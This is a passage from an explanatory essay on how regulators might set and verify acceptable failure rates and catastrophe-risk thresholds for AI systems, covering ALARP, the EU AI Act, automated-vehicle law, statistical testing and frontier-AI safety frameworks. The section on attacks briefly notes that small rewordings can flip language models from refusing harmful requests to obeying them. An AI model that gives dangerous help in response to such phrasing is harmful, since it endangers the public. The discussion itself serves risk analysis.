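It is much harder to put a price on discrimination or on a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. An alternative is to set limits as HSE does for some hazardous chemicals with no known safe level. HSE sets the maximum exposure at what is reasonably practicable in the work where exposure is hardest to control, then requires every employer to go as far below it as is reasonably practicable. A regulator could cap the rate at which AI systems wrongly reject applicants in the same way. But such a cap would reflect what companies can achieve,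 which may be worse than applicants should have to accept. Where a harm violates someone's rights, a ban or a right of appeal may be more appropriate than a cap.

Limits are hardest to set for a system that creates some risks while removing larger ones. Suppose robotaxis would kill two bystanders a year, or one if the company adopts the £6 million measure, and human drivers would kill five on the same trips. If the measure raises fares so much that a quarter of the trips go back to human drivers, the total is 2 deaths (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5). The city would have spent £6 million a year without reducing deaths.

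Under HSE's guidance, the company would normally ignore this. A railway, for instance, doesn't have to consider whether higher fares will lead passengers to drive instead, which is more dangerous, because it can't control or reliably predict what they will do. HSE says the government may properly consider such effects. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce makes a similar argument about nuclear power. It calculates that one large reactor could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. Regulators can't count this benefit in individual decisions, but the government could count it when deciding how much risk is tolerable.

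This division of labour would work for robotaxis too. The government would decide whether they make a city safer overall and how high the disproportion factor should be. The company would then have to reduce the risks under its control. Otherwise, the company could resist almost any safety measure by arguing that higher fares would make passengers go back to human drivers.

The formula also gives no special weight to people who end up worse off, such as wheelchair users if robotaxis hit them more often than human drivers do. When several designs would be ALARP, Menon and colleagues describe two ways to share out safety improvements: reducing the highest risk first, or giving every group a similar reduction. They recommend the first when a group bears a disproportionate share of the risk without justification. That would favour a design that protects wheelchair users over another that prevents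 the same number of deaths.

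## What AI rules require and whether a limit can be verified

Laws for AI, and for products that contain it, set different tests from ALARP and mostly leave someone else to choose the acceptable failure rate. Even when a regulator chooses a rate, showing that a system meets it can take millions of trials, and the next update may make the result out of date.

### Three legal standards

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as inferring students' emotions in class, and applies most of its requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include software that grades exams, screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a medical device. For these systems, the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep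 reviewing them throughout the system's life. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

Providers must also test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. This is the closest Article 9 comes to setting a failure rate, but it gives no figure. One maker of hiring software might decide before testing that it will tolerate wrongly rejecting 5% of qualified applicants, while a competitor might choose 0.5%. Both would have a threshold, and the article doesn't specify which is appropriate. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion on privacy. Teichmann expects regulators and standards bodies to work out acceptable levels over time.

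Providers don't have to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

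Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses human drivers as a benchmark. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles*, requires ministers to write principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* points out.

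The UK's safety principles for automated vehicles are not yet final. The government consulted on ten draft principles until 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the finished statement. The government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the secondary legislation.

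Someone will also have to turn "careful and competent" into a crash rate. Crash statistics cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. If careful drivers covered 80% of the miles and had 40% of the crashes, the benchmark would be half the average crash rate. But police records don't sort drivers this way, and it would be hard to do so after a crash because almost anyone who has just caused one looks careless.

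A fleet could meet the benchmark and still make the roads more dangerous. Suppose average drivers injure four people per million miles, and both careful drivers and robotaxis injure two. If robotaxis replace a million miles of driving by average drivers but cover 2.5 million miles, because they often run empty and attract people who used to take the train, injuries rise from four to five. The requirement to improve road safety overall guards against this.

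The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, already covers diagnostic software. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", by which it means as far as they can "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, a surgical tool that cuts with electric current would cause fewer burns at low power, but the manufacturer doesn't have to lower the power if the tool would no longer cut properly, because patients would be worse off.

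| Law | Test for the remaining risk | Kind of limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | "Judged to be acceptable" | A process, with thresholds chosen by the provider | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, with safer roads overall | Human benchmark | Consultation on draft principles has closed |
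| EU Medical Device Regulation | As low as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk | A process, with benefits weighed against risks | Applies now |

### "As far as possible" or as far as reasonable

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act also required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but left out the medical rule's reference to benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that this wording was unworkable. A provider can always run another test or add another safeguard, so one that took the wording literally would never finish.

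They drew on the experience with medical devices, where an international standard had treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The European Commission objected in 2010, and a revised European version ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document, so a rule meant to be strict encouraged companies to hide how they decided.

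In practice, manufacturers could satisfy the rule by showing that they followed the "state of the art", which came to mean roughly good industry practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI, and doubted that industry practice was a good guide to how much risk the public should bear. In early 2023, for instance, Google planned to "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept because it was worried about competition from OpenAI.

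They preferred a test of reasonableness, like the one in negligence law. Courts in English-speaking countries consider how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent most road deaths, but hardly anyone thinks it reasonable. Under the same test, if a system does little good, its remaining risk may be unacceptable even after its maker has done everything possible to reduce it.

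One objection is that companies would be weighing their own costs against other people's safety. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that companies can at least infer from "as far as possible" that regulators won't tolerate recklessness. In response to the objection, they propose using ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which weights the comparison towards safety, and giving regulators and the people affected a say in the judgement.

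The final Act replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible" and limited the duty to identify risks to those that are "reasonably foreseeable". It covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information. But legislators rejected the European Parliament's proposals to require that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and to involve outside experts and stakeholders in reducing risks.

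This leaves at least three readings of Article 9. Suppose a safeguard, like the £6 million robotaxi measure, costs three times the value assigned to the lives it would save. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the provider refuse it, while ALARP would require it if the disproportion factor were 3 or more. Read literally, "technically feasible" would require it even if it cost 300 times that value. Teichmann reads the article as a form of ALARP, but the article doesn't mention gross disproportion, and no court ruling or finished standard has settled which reading is correct.

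The criticism that the rule demands the impossible is weaker than it was in 2023, because the words "reasonably" and "appropriate" let courts consider cost. The criticism about who decides still applies almost in full, because the article doesn't specify who decides and many providers will assess their own systems. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also note that standards bodies consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights.

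### How the public would classify AI systems

The Act's risk classes don't match public opinion very well. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola et al., 2026) surveyed about 1,400 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about 48 AI systems. The researchers classified 10 of these as banned under the Act, 26 as high-risk, and 12, such as a program that summarises books, as minimal-risk, with few or no binding duties.

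Each person read one-line descriptions of four systems chosen at random. They rated how much risk each system posed to 13 rights and values, such as health, equal treatment and democracy, from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk). They then said whether each one should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

People saw moderate risk almost everywhere. Average ratings across systems ranged from 2.57 for risk to the environment to 3.76 for risk to personal data. Banned systems usually scored higher than minimal-risk ones, but even the largest gap, for risk to personal liberty, was only 0.67 points. Lima and colleagues would have expected banned systems to score around 6 and minimal-risk systems no more than 2 if people's ratings had matched the Act's risk categories.

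Most people wanted regulation for systems in every class, and few wanted bans. For two of the systems that the Act prohibits, about one person in four supported a ban. Answers were similar in all four countries, though Germans and Americans were slightly more willing to ban the prohibited systems. People rated accuracy, robustness and safety as the most important of the Act's requirements and human oversight as the least important, but the ratings differed by only about half a point.

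The small gaps between classes may partly reflect the survey's design. The description "An AI system intended to be used to summarize books" doesn't specify what could go wrong, so people may have imagined very different products and chosen ratings near the middle. "Regulated in some way" could also mean anything from a warning label to a strict limit on errors. The study is good evidence that people want some rules for nearly all AI, but it didn't measure how often people would accept any of these systems failing.

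### A certificate for a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to add the missing numbers. A public authority would first set a maximum failure probability and define the conditions in which it applies. Engineers could then use a statistical test to check whether a particular system stays below that maximum, but they wouldn't decide how many failures are acceptable. The paper compares the authority's choice to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in return for mobility.

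Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians in camera images. The test has four steps:

1. Take an image in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies, for example with glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise.
2. Run the network on each copy and record how confident it is in its best wrong answer.
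3. Fit a bell curve to these scores, and use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
4. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for chance. The network passes if the total is below the authority's maximum.

The tester doesn't need to see inside the network, so a regulator could test a company's product without access to its code. Anyone with access to the system could also repeat the test, which makes the result easier to challenge than paperwork. Under Article 9, such a certificate could serve as evidence that a system meets its threshold.

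But the test starts from images that the network already gets right, so a network that missed 5% of pedestrians in clear, unaltered images could still pass. It also relies on the bell curve to estimate failures too rare to observe, and a curve that fits the common scores well can be badly wrong about the rarest ones. Levy and Perl acknowledge that when language models are tested with typing errors in their input, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, and that the formal guarantee fails when they don't.

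The emergency brake example uses a limit of one failure in a billion hours, which is far beyond the accuracy the method has demonstrated. In one check on a language model, the method estimated that the model would withstand 94.44% of typing errors, when the exact figure was 94.61%. The error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it.

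### What a clean record proves

The simplest way to verify a limit is to use the system many times and count the failures. If each use has a probability *p* of failure and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *p* × *n* is about 3. So after *n* uses without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

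The table shows how many clean trials this takes, and how long an expert would need to check them at one minute each.

| Limit to verify | Clean trials needed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 25 working years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25,000 working years |

Most of the Swedish public wanted AI that never fails when it triages chest pain, but no number of trials can show that a system meets that standard. A program that caught all 300 emergencies in a trial might still miss almost 1 in 100 in use.

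A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. At 1 in 10 million, the chance is 74%. After one failure, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total instead of 3 million.

A chatbot with a billion uses a day would reach 3 million uses in less than five minutes. It is hard to find out which answers were wrong, though, because many users never notice. These uses also expose real people to a failure rate that nobody has verified. Testing before release avoids exposing them, but artificial questions may not resemble the ones people actually ask.

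In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone could say with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

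The distances now look more achievable, because Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, with thousands of cars instead of 100. But 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The cars and their software must also stay the same throughout.

Regulators can learn much faster from common failures than from rare ones. Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the places where Waymo operates, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. This is why the evidence on Waymo's injury crashes is much stronger than the evidence on deaths. Injury crashes are a useful guide to deaths only if a system that prevents injury crashes also prevents deaths, and a car that rarely crashes could still have a rare, fatal fault at high speed.

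### How aviation justifies one in a billion

Levy and Perl borrow their limit from aviation, where it applies to safety-critical functions such as flight control. No manufacturer verifies the limit by flying, which would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft.

Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. If each of three independent systems fails once in 1,000 hours and the aircraft needs only one of them, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each system to that 1,000-hour rate takes only 3,000 hours. For software, the DO-178 standard requires developers to follow a strict, documented process and show that a program meets its specification.

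According to Levy and Perl, no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under this standard. That record depends on what counts as a failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor because it correctly followed a flawed specification.

Neural networks often lack a complete specification to check them against. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, names this as a major obstacle to showing that AI is safe, along with the difficulty of seeing how a network reaches its decisions. Adding more copies of the same network doesn't help much because they make the same mistakes, as a tumour-reading program does when it is run twice.

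Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before concentrating on the AI component. Adding a different kind of safeguard can make a low failure rate easier to verify. Suppose an AI program that controls a crane fails once in 1,000 lifts, and so does a mechanical limiter that stops the crane from swinging too far. If the two fail independently, an accident happens once in a million lifts. Engineers can support that figure with about 3,000 failure-free trials of each part, instead of 3 million of the whole crane.

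The calculation depends heavily on the AI program and the limiter failing independently. If 1 in 100 of the AI program's failures came from a power surge that also disabled the limiter, accidents would happen about once in 90,000 lifts, roughly 11 times as often. Engineers would need evidence about shared causes as well as separate tests of the two parts.

### Updates, new conditions and untested inputs

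A statistical bound applies only to the version tested. If a company releases an update every month and each version needs 3 million clean trials, the company may never finish testing a version before replacing it. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. Their automated test would make this easier but would still miss failures it doesn't measure. A company could reuse older evidence if it could show that an update affected only one function, but this is hard with a neural network because retraining can change its behaviour in unexpected places.

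Some systems keep learning while in use, so there is no fixed version to test. Adelard says their developers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. Its report therefore mostly covers systems that stop learning before release.

A system's failure rate can also change when its software doesn't. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 1 in 1,000 night trips and never by day. If 1% of the test trips are at night, its failure rate in the test is 1 in 100,000. If the company later makes half its deliveries at night, the rate rises to 1 in 2,000, 50 times higher, even though the test was accurate for the original mix of trips.

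Similar trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Three million trips on the same streets in the same dry month provide little evidence about driving in snow. If the trips fell into 3,000 groups so similar that every trip in a group would succeed or fail together, they would count as only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million.

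Even when a bound on the overall failure rate is correct, the system may always fail for one group of people. Suppose a car never recognises one rare type of wheelchair, and meets one on 1 in 10 million trips. There is a 74% chance that 3 million random test trips won't include any. The fault would also leave the car within a limit of 1 failure in a million trips, so the limit wouldn't protect people who use that wheelchair. Random testing is a poor way to find such cases, so developers also need to look for them deliberately.

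Attackers also look for rare inputs that make a system fail. Someone who finds a phrase that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions can use it thousands of times, even if it would rarely come up by chance. Levy and Perl's certificate does not cover deliberate attacks. They also cite a study in which small changes in wording or format made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

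One partial remedy is to permit a system only in the conditions its tests covered. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions, such as extreme weather, and makes a car slow down or stop safely. The monitor would need testing too, because it has to recognise conditions the car's developers may never have seen. A monitor that misses one dangerous condition in ten prevents at most 90% of the failures from those conditions.

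## Rare failures that could kill very many people

A failure rate doesn't measure how many people one failure can kill. Suppose a chatbot gives a fatally wrong medical answer once in a billion uses, and gives a terrorist decisive help with a biological weapon once in 10 trillion uses. At a billion uses a day, the wrong answers kill 365 people a year. The chatbot helps a terrorist 10,000 times less often, about once in 27 years, but if each attack kills 100,000 people, the average is about 3,650 deaths a year, ten times as many as from the wrong answers.

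In most years there would be no attack, and the deaths recorded from the chatbot would be less than a tenth of its true average toll. Regulators of hazardous industries therefore often limit societal risk separately from the risk to any one person.

### Frequency-number curves

A frequency-number curve, or F-N curve, shows how often a system causes accidents of each size. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Suppose an AI program controls the valves at a chemical plant, and engineers expect three kinds of accident:

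- a leak that kills one person, once in 100 years
- a fire that kills 20 people, once in 2,000 years
- a toxic cloud that kills 500 people, once in 100,000 years

All three kill at least one person, so the curve starts at the sum of their frequencies, about 1 in 95 a year. At 20 deaths it has fallen to about 1 in 1,960, because only the fire and the cloud kill that many people. From 21 to 500 deaths it is 1 in 100,000.

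HSE uses one reference point for such curves. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The plant in the example is well below this limit. HSE took the figure from the risk people had been living with near the industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, so the limit is a form of revealed preference.

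A limit set at a single point does not cover accidents that kill 10 people or 1,000. Regulators who want to cover these too usually draw a straight line on a graph of frequency against deaths, where each step along either axis is a factor of ten. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be ten times rarer if the line has a slope of −1, or 100 times rarer if it has a slope of −2, which Dutch regulators have used for chemical sites.

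The choice of slope matters a great deal. The table compares a robotaxi fleet that kills one person a year, in separate crashes, with a plant-control program that has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people. Both lines pass through HSE's point, though HSE doesn't extend that point this way.

| | Robotaxi fleet | Plant-control program |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of ten years without a death | Almost none | 99% |
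| Yearly limit with a slope of −1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| How far the system exceeds it | 100 times | 100 times |
| Yearly limit with a slope of −2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 million |
| How far the system exceeds it | 2 times | 2,000 times |

The two systems are equally far from acceptable under the gentler slope. Under the steeper one, the fleet needs to halve its deaths, while the program needs to become 2,000 times safer. Anyone who judged them by ten years of accident records would almost certainly prefer the program.

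Existing limits on the risk of large accidents vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Part of the gap may come from what each limit covers, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole transport network. But a regulator who wanted to copy an existing limit for AI could find precedents for very different numbers.

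Britain also enforces such limits less strictly than they are written. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in risks that are purely societal. HSE asks companies to take cheap measures voluntarily and expects larger improvements when old plants reach the end of their lives.

### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

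A slope steeper than −1 means society should pay more to prevent 1,000 deaths in one accident than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. People tend to dread large accidents more, but that doesn't settle whether a regulator should treat them as worse.

The best argument for the steeper slope is that the harm grows faster than the death toll. When a car kills someone, the hospital still works and the victim's family still has neighbours who can help. An accident that kills 1,000 people in one town can overwhelm its hospitals, so that people die of injuries they would otherwise have survived. It can also wipe out whole families and destroy trust in the authorities that were supposed to prevent it. A large enough catastrophe could leave nobody to rebuild.

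One argument against giving extra weight to large accidents is that a death is just as bad for the person who dies, however many others die that day. Suppose £20 million would prevent either one expected death a year from large accidents or ten from road crashes. A regulator who spends it on large accidents lets nine more people die each year on average. Those nine people would have good reason to object that the regulator valued their lives less because they would die in separate accidents.

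The second argument seems stronger for accidents that kill hundreds or thousands, because a regulator can count the wider harm directly. If 1,000 deaths in one town led to 500 more in overloaded hospitals, the regulator should count 1,500 deaths, which would justify a limit 1.5 times stricter. Moving from a slope of −1 to −2 makes the limit for 1,000 deaths 20 times stricter, and the wider harm would have to be much larger to justify that.

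The two sides largely agree about a catastrophe that could end civilisation. The wider harm, including the loss of everyone who would have lived later, could far exceed the immediate deaths, so even someone who simply adds up harms would want an extremely low limit on the risk.

Another reason to be strict is that the yearly chance of a toxic cloud is partly a guess. Uncertainty is also a reason for the disproportion factor in ALARP. But it would be more transparent to include the uncertainty in the estimate and leave the limit unchanged.

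### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are the AI systems most likely to cause deaths on this scale. A *risk threshold* sets how likely a given harm from such a model may be before the company must stop or add safeguards. For example, a government might forbid releasing a model that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000.

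AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead. These require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they are only a rough guide to it, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself.

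Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company setting a risk threshold first decide which harms it covers, over what period, in which places, and through what chain of causes. Narrower thresholds should be stricter, because an AI company that split one risk into ten and kept the same limit for each could allow ten times as much risk overall. American rocket regulators, for example, used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards, such as explosive debris, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which barely changed the total.

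The next step is to choose the level, using revealed preference, other industries' limits or cost-benefit analysis. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Maritime regulators offer a partial model. They calculated airline revenue per aviation death, using revenue as a measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model made it. Whoever sets the level must also decide how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and whether it is worse to block a safe model or release a dangerous one.

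A risk threshold can help to set a capability threshold. Suppose the limit is the 1 in 100,000 above. If ten groups a year attempt a large attack, and one in ten gets past the model's safeguards, the model helps with one attempt a year on average. To stay within the limit, it can raise that attempt's chance of success by no more than 1 in 100,000. If 100 groups try, the model helps with ten attempts, and can raise each one's chance of success by no more than 1 in a million. Nobody knows the number of groups precisely, so the permitted capability is just as uncertain.

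For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, mainly because the risks are hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates depend on models and expert judgement, and they may leave out dangers nobody has thought of. A company wanting to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. If honest estimates for one model ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, a strict rule would mostly reward the company for choosing an estimator who gave a low figure.

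Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could instead require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Until estimates of risk improve, they would rely mainly on capability thresholds, set with the help of risk thresholds.

The weakness of this approach is that a company can overrule a threshold that only informs its decisions. Fixing a limit in advance is useful partly because it stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Letting a regulator veto the release, an option Koessler and colleagues mention, would do more to prevent this than notifying the company's own board.

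### What developers say they will tolerate

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

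Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. In their frameworks, the companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Many also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a commitment like that.

The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. Some of the researchers also helped write the risk management proposal on which they based their criteria. Companies also revise their frameworks, so the scores apply only to the versions in force in late 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation.

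In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast the numerical limits of aviation and nuclear power with the capability thresholds that AI companies use. They note that these thresholds mostly reflect whether a harm is possible and often leave out how likely it is, which makes it hard to judge how strong the safeguards need to be.

They also criticise the way many companies measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If a company compares each new model with its last one, total risk can grow without any single release looking dangerous. For example, if a company accepts a 20% increase each time, the risk after ten releases is more than six times what it was at the start.

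Comparing a new model with competitors' models can have a similar effect across the industry. Once one company releases a dangerous model, a second can argue that its own adds little risk. The argument may be correct, because blocking the second model wouldn't remove the first. But if every company reasons this way, the most reckless one sets the safety standard for all of them.

### Australians and airline safety

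The public seems to want far stricter limits than developers have set. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, and writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than that by expert forecasters' estimates and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates.

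The 94% figure is hard to interpret. "Expect" can mean either "demand" or "predict", and Noetel's article doesn't include the wording of the question. Few respondents can have had 1 in 30 million in mind, so many may have meant only that AI should be very safe. They also didn't have to give anything up to ask for airline-level safety in a survey. The same was true of the Chinese and Korean respondents who set strict limits for road deaths. In a discussion of the 2024 survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, one of the researchers was unsure whether people would have answered differently if the trade-offs had been more prominent.

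The multiple of 4,000 depends on how one compares a risk per flight with a risk over many decades. The forecasters' lowest estimate of the risk of a catastrophe is 2% by 2100, or about 1 in 3,700 a year if the risk is constant. The table shows how many times riskier than flying this makes AI, for different measures of aviation risk and different death tolls from the catastrophe.

| Measure of aviation risk | If it kills everyone | If it kills a tenth of humanity |
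|---|---|---|
| One flight (1 in 30 million) | 8,100 | 810 |
| Five flights a year (1 in 6 million) | 1,600 | 160 |
| Average person in the world (150 deaths a year) | 14,000 | 1,400 |

Noetel also compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At 300 people each, that would be about 550,000 deaths a year, roughly 3,700 times the 150 deaths a year in aviation. So the figure of 4,000 is probably a ratio of average yearly deaths, even though the article presents it next to the risk per flight.

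The exact multiple therefore doesn't mean much, but every figure in the table is above 100. If the 2% forecast is about right, AI is much more dangerous than flying on any of these measures.

It is much less clear that the forecast is right. Noetel gives a range of 2% to 12% for expert forecasters. They have good records in prediction tournaments, but success with events a year or two away is weak evidence of accuracy about a unique event decades from now. Someone who thought the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 in 10,000 would consider AI only about eight times as dangerous as taking five flights a year.

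In the survey, 80% of Australians said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half said they would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

That refusal is very cautious. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death takes away 0.4 years on average, while the offer adds 20. People who refuse may care about future generations, be especially averse to catastrophe, or doubt the benefits. But about half didn't refuse, even though a 1% risk of catastrophe is far above any limit safety regulators use. So the demand for airline-level safety may weaken once people consider what they would get in return.

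### Expert estimates of catastrophe

In the survey of 272 AI experts mentioned earlier, respondents gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies did nothing new (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They gave dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the highest chance, at 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to about 12%, but they still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

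In this survey, a "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so it didn't have to kill anyone. Cybercrime or unemployment could cause losses that large much more easily than AI could kill a million people. The percentages can't be added together, because one event could belong to several categories.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may be more worried than most. Some volunteered for the survey, and the experts rated only the risks they specialise in and weren't chosen for their forecasting record. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though these are for catastrophes that kill about 800 million people.

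Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This holds even after a large discount. Suppose only one in 100 of these catastrophes would kill a million people. The yearly chance of a million deaths would then be about 1 in 4,700. Extending HSE's reference point with a slope of −1 gives a limit of 1 in 100 million, about 20,000 times lower. (HSE never intended its figure for accidents that large, but a more lenient limit for a million deaths than for 50 would make no sense.)

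Some people who build these systems give high estimates too. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that the estimate covers the next ten years and assumes a lack of proper safeguards, and that Hubinger considers current risks low. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year for every person alive, roughly 100 times HSE's upper limit for a member of the public. But this is one person's judgement, and the overall chance would be lower if proper safeguards are likely.

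Concern extends beyond AI specialists. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of people working in national security, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. The minimum of that estimate, a 5% chance of 10 million deaths, equals 500,000 expected deaths.

### Why development continues

No ordinary safety regulator would allow a power station with a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. AI development continues partly because many people don't believe the estimates of extinction risk from AI, and people who think extinction is very unlikely have no reason to stop building AI because of it. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggests they are not concerned. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree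 on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that experts too are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk.

Some people with high estimates of the risk may work at AI companies because they expect the benefits to outweigh it. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. This is a serious argument against delay, but 6 million is less than 0.1% of the world's population, so a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by just 0.1 percentage points. On this assumption, the ten-year delay in the Australian survey would lead to 60 million deaths. If the catastrophe it made less likely was extinction, it would save about 360 million lives on average, even without counting future generations.

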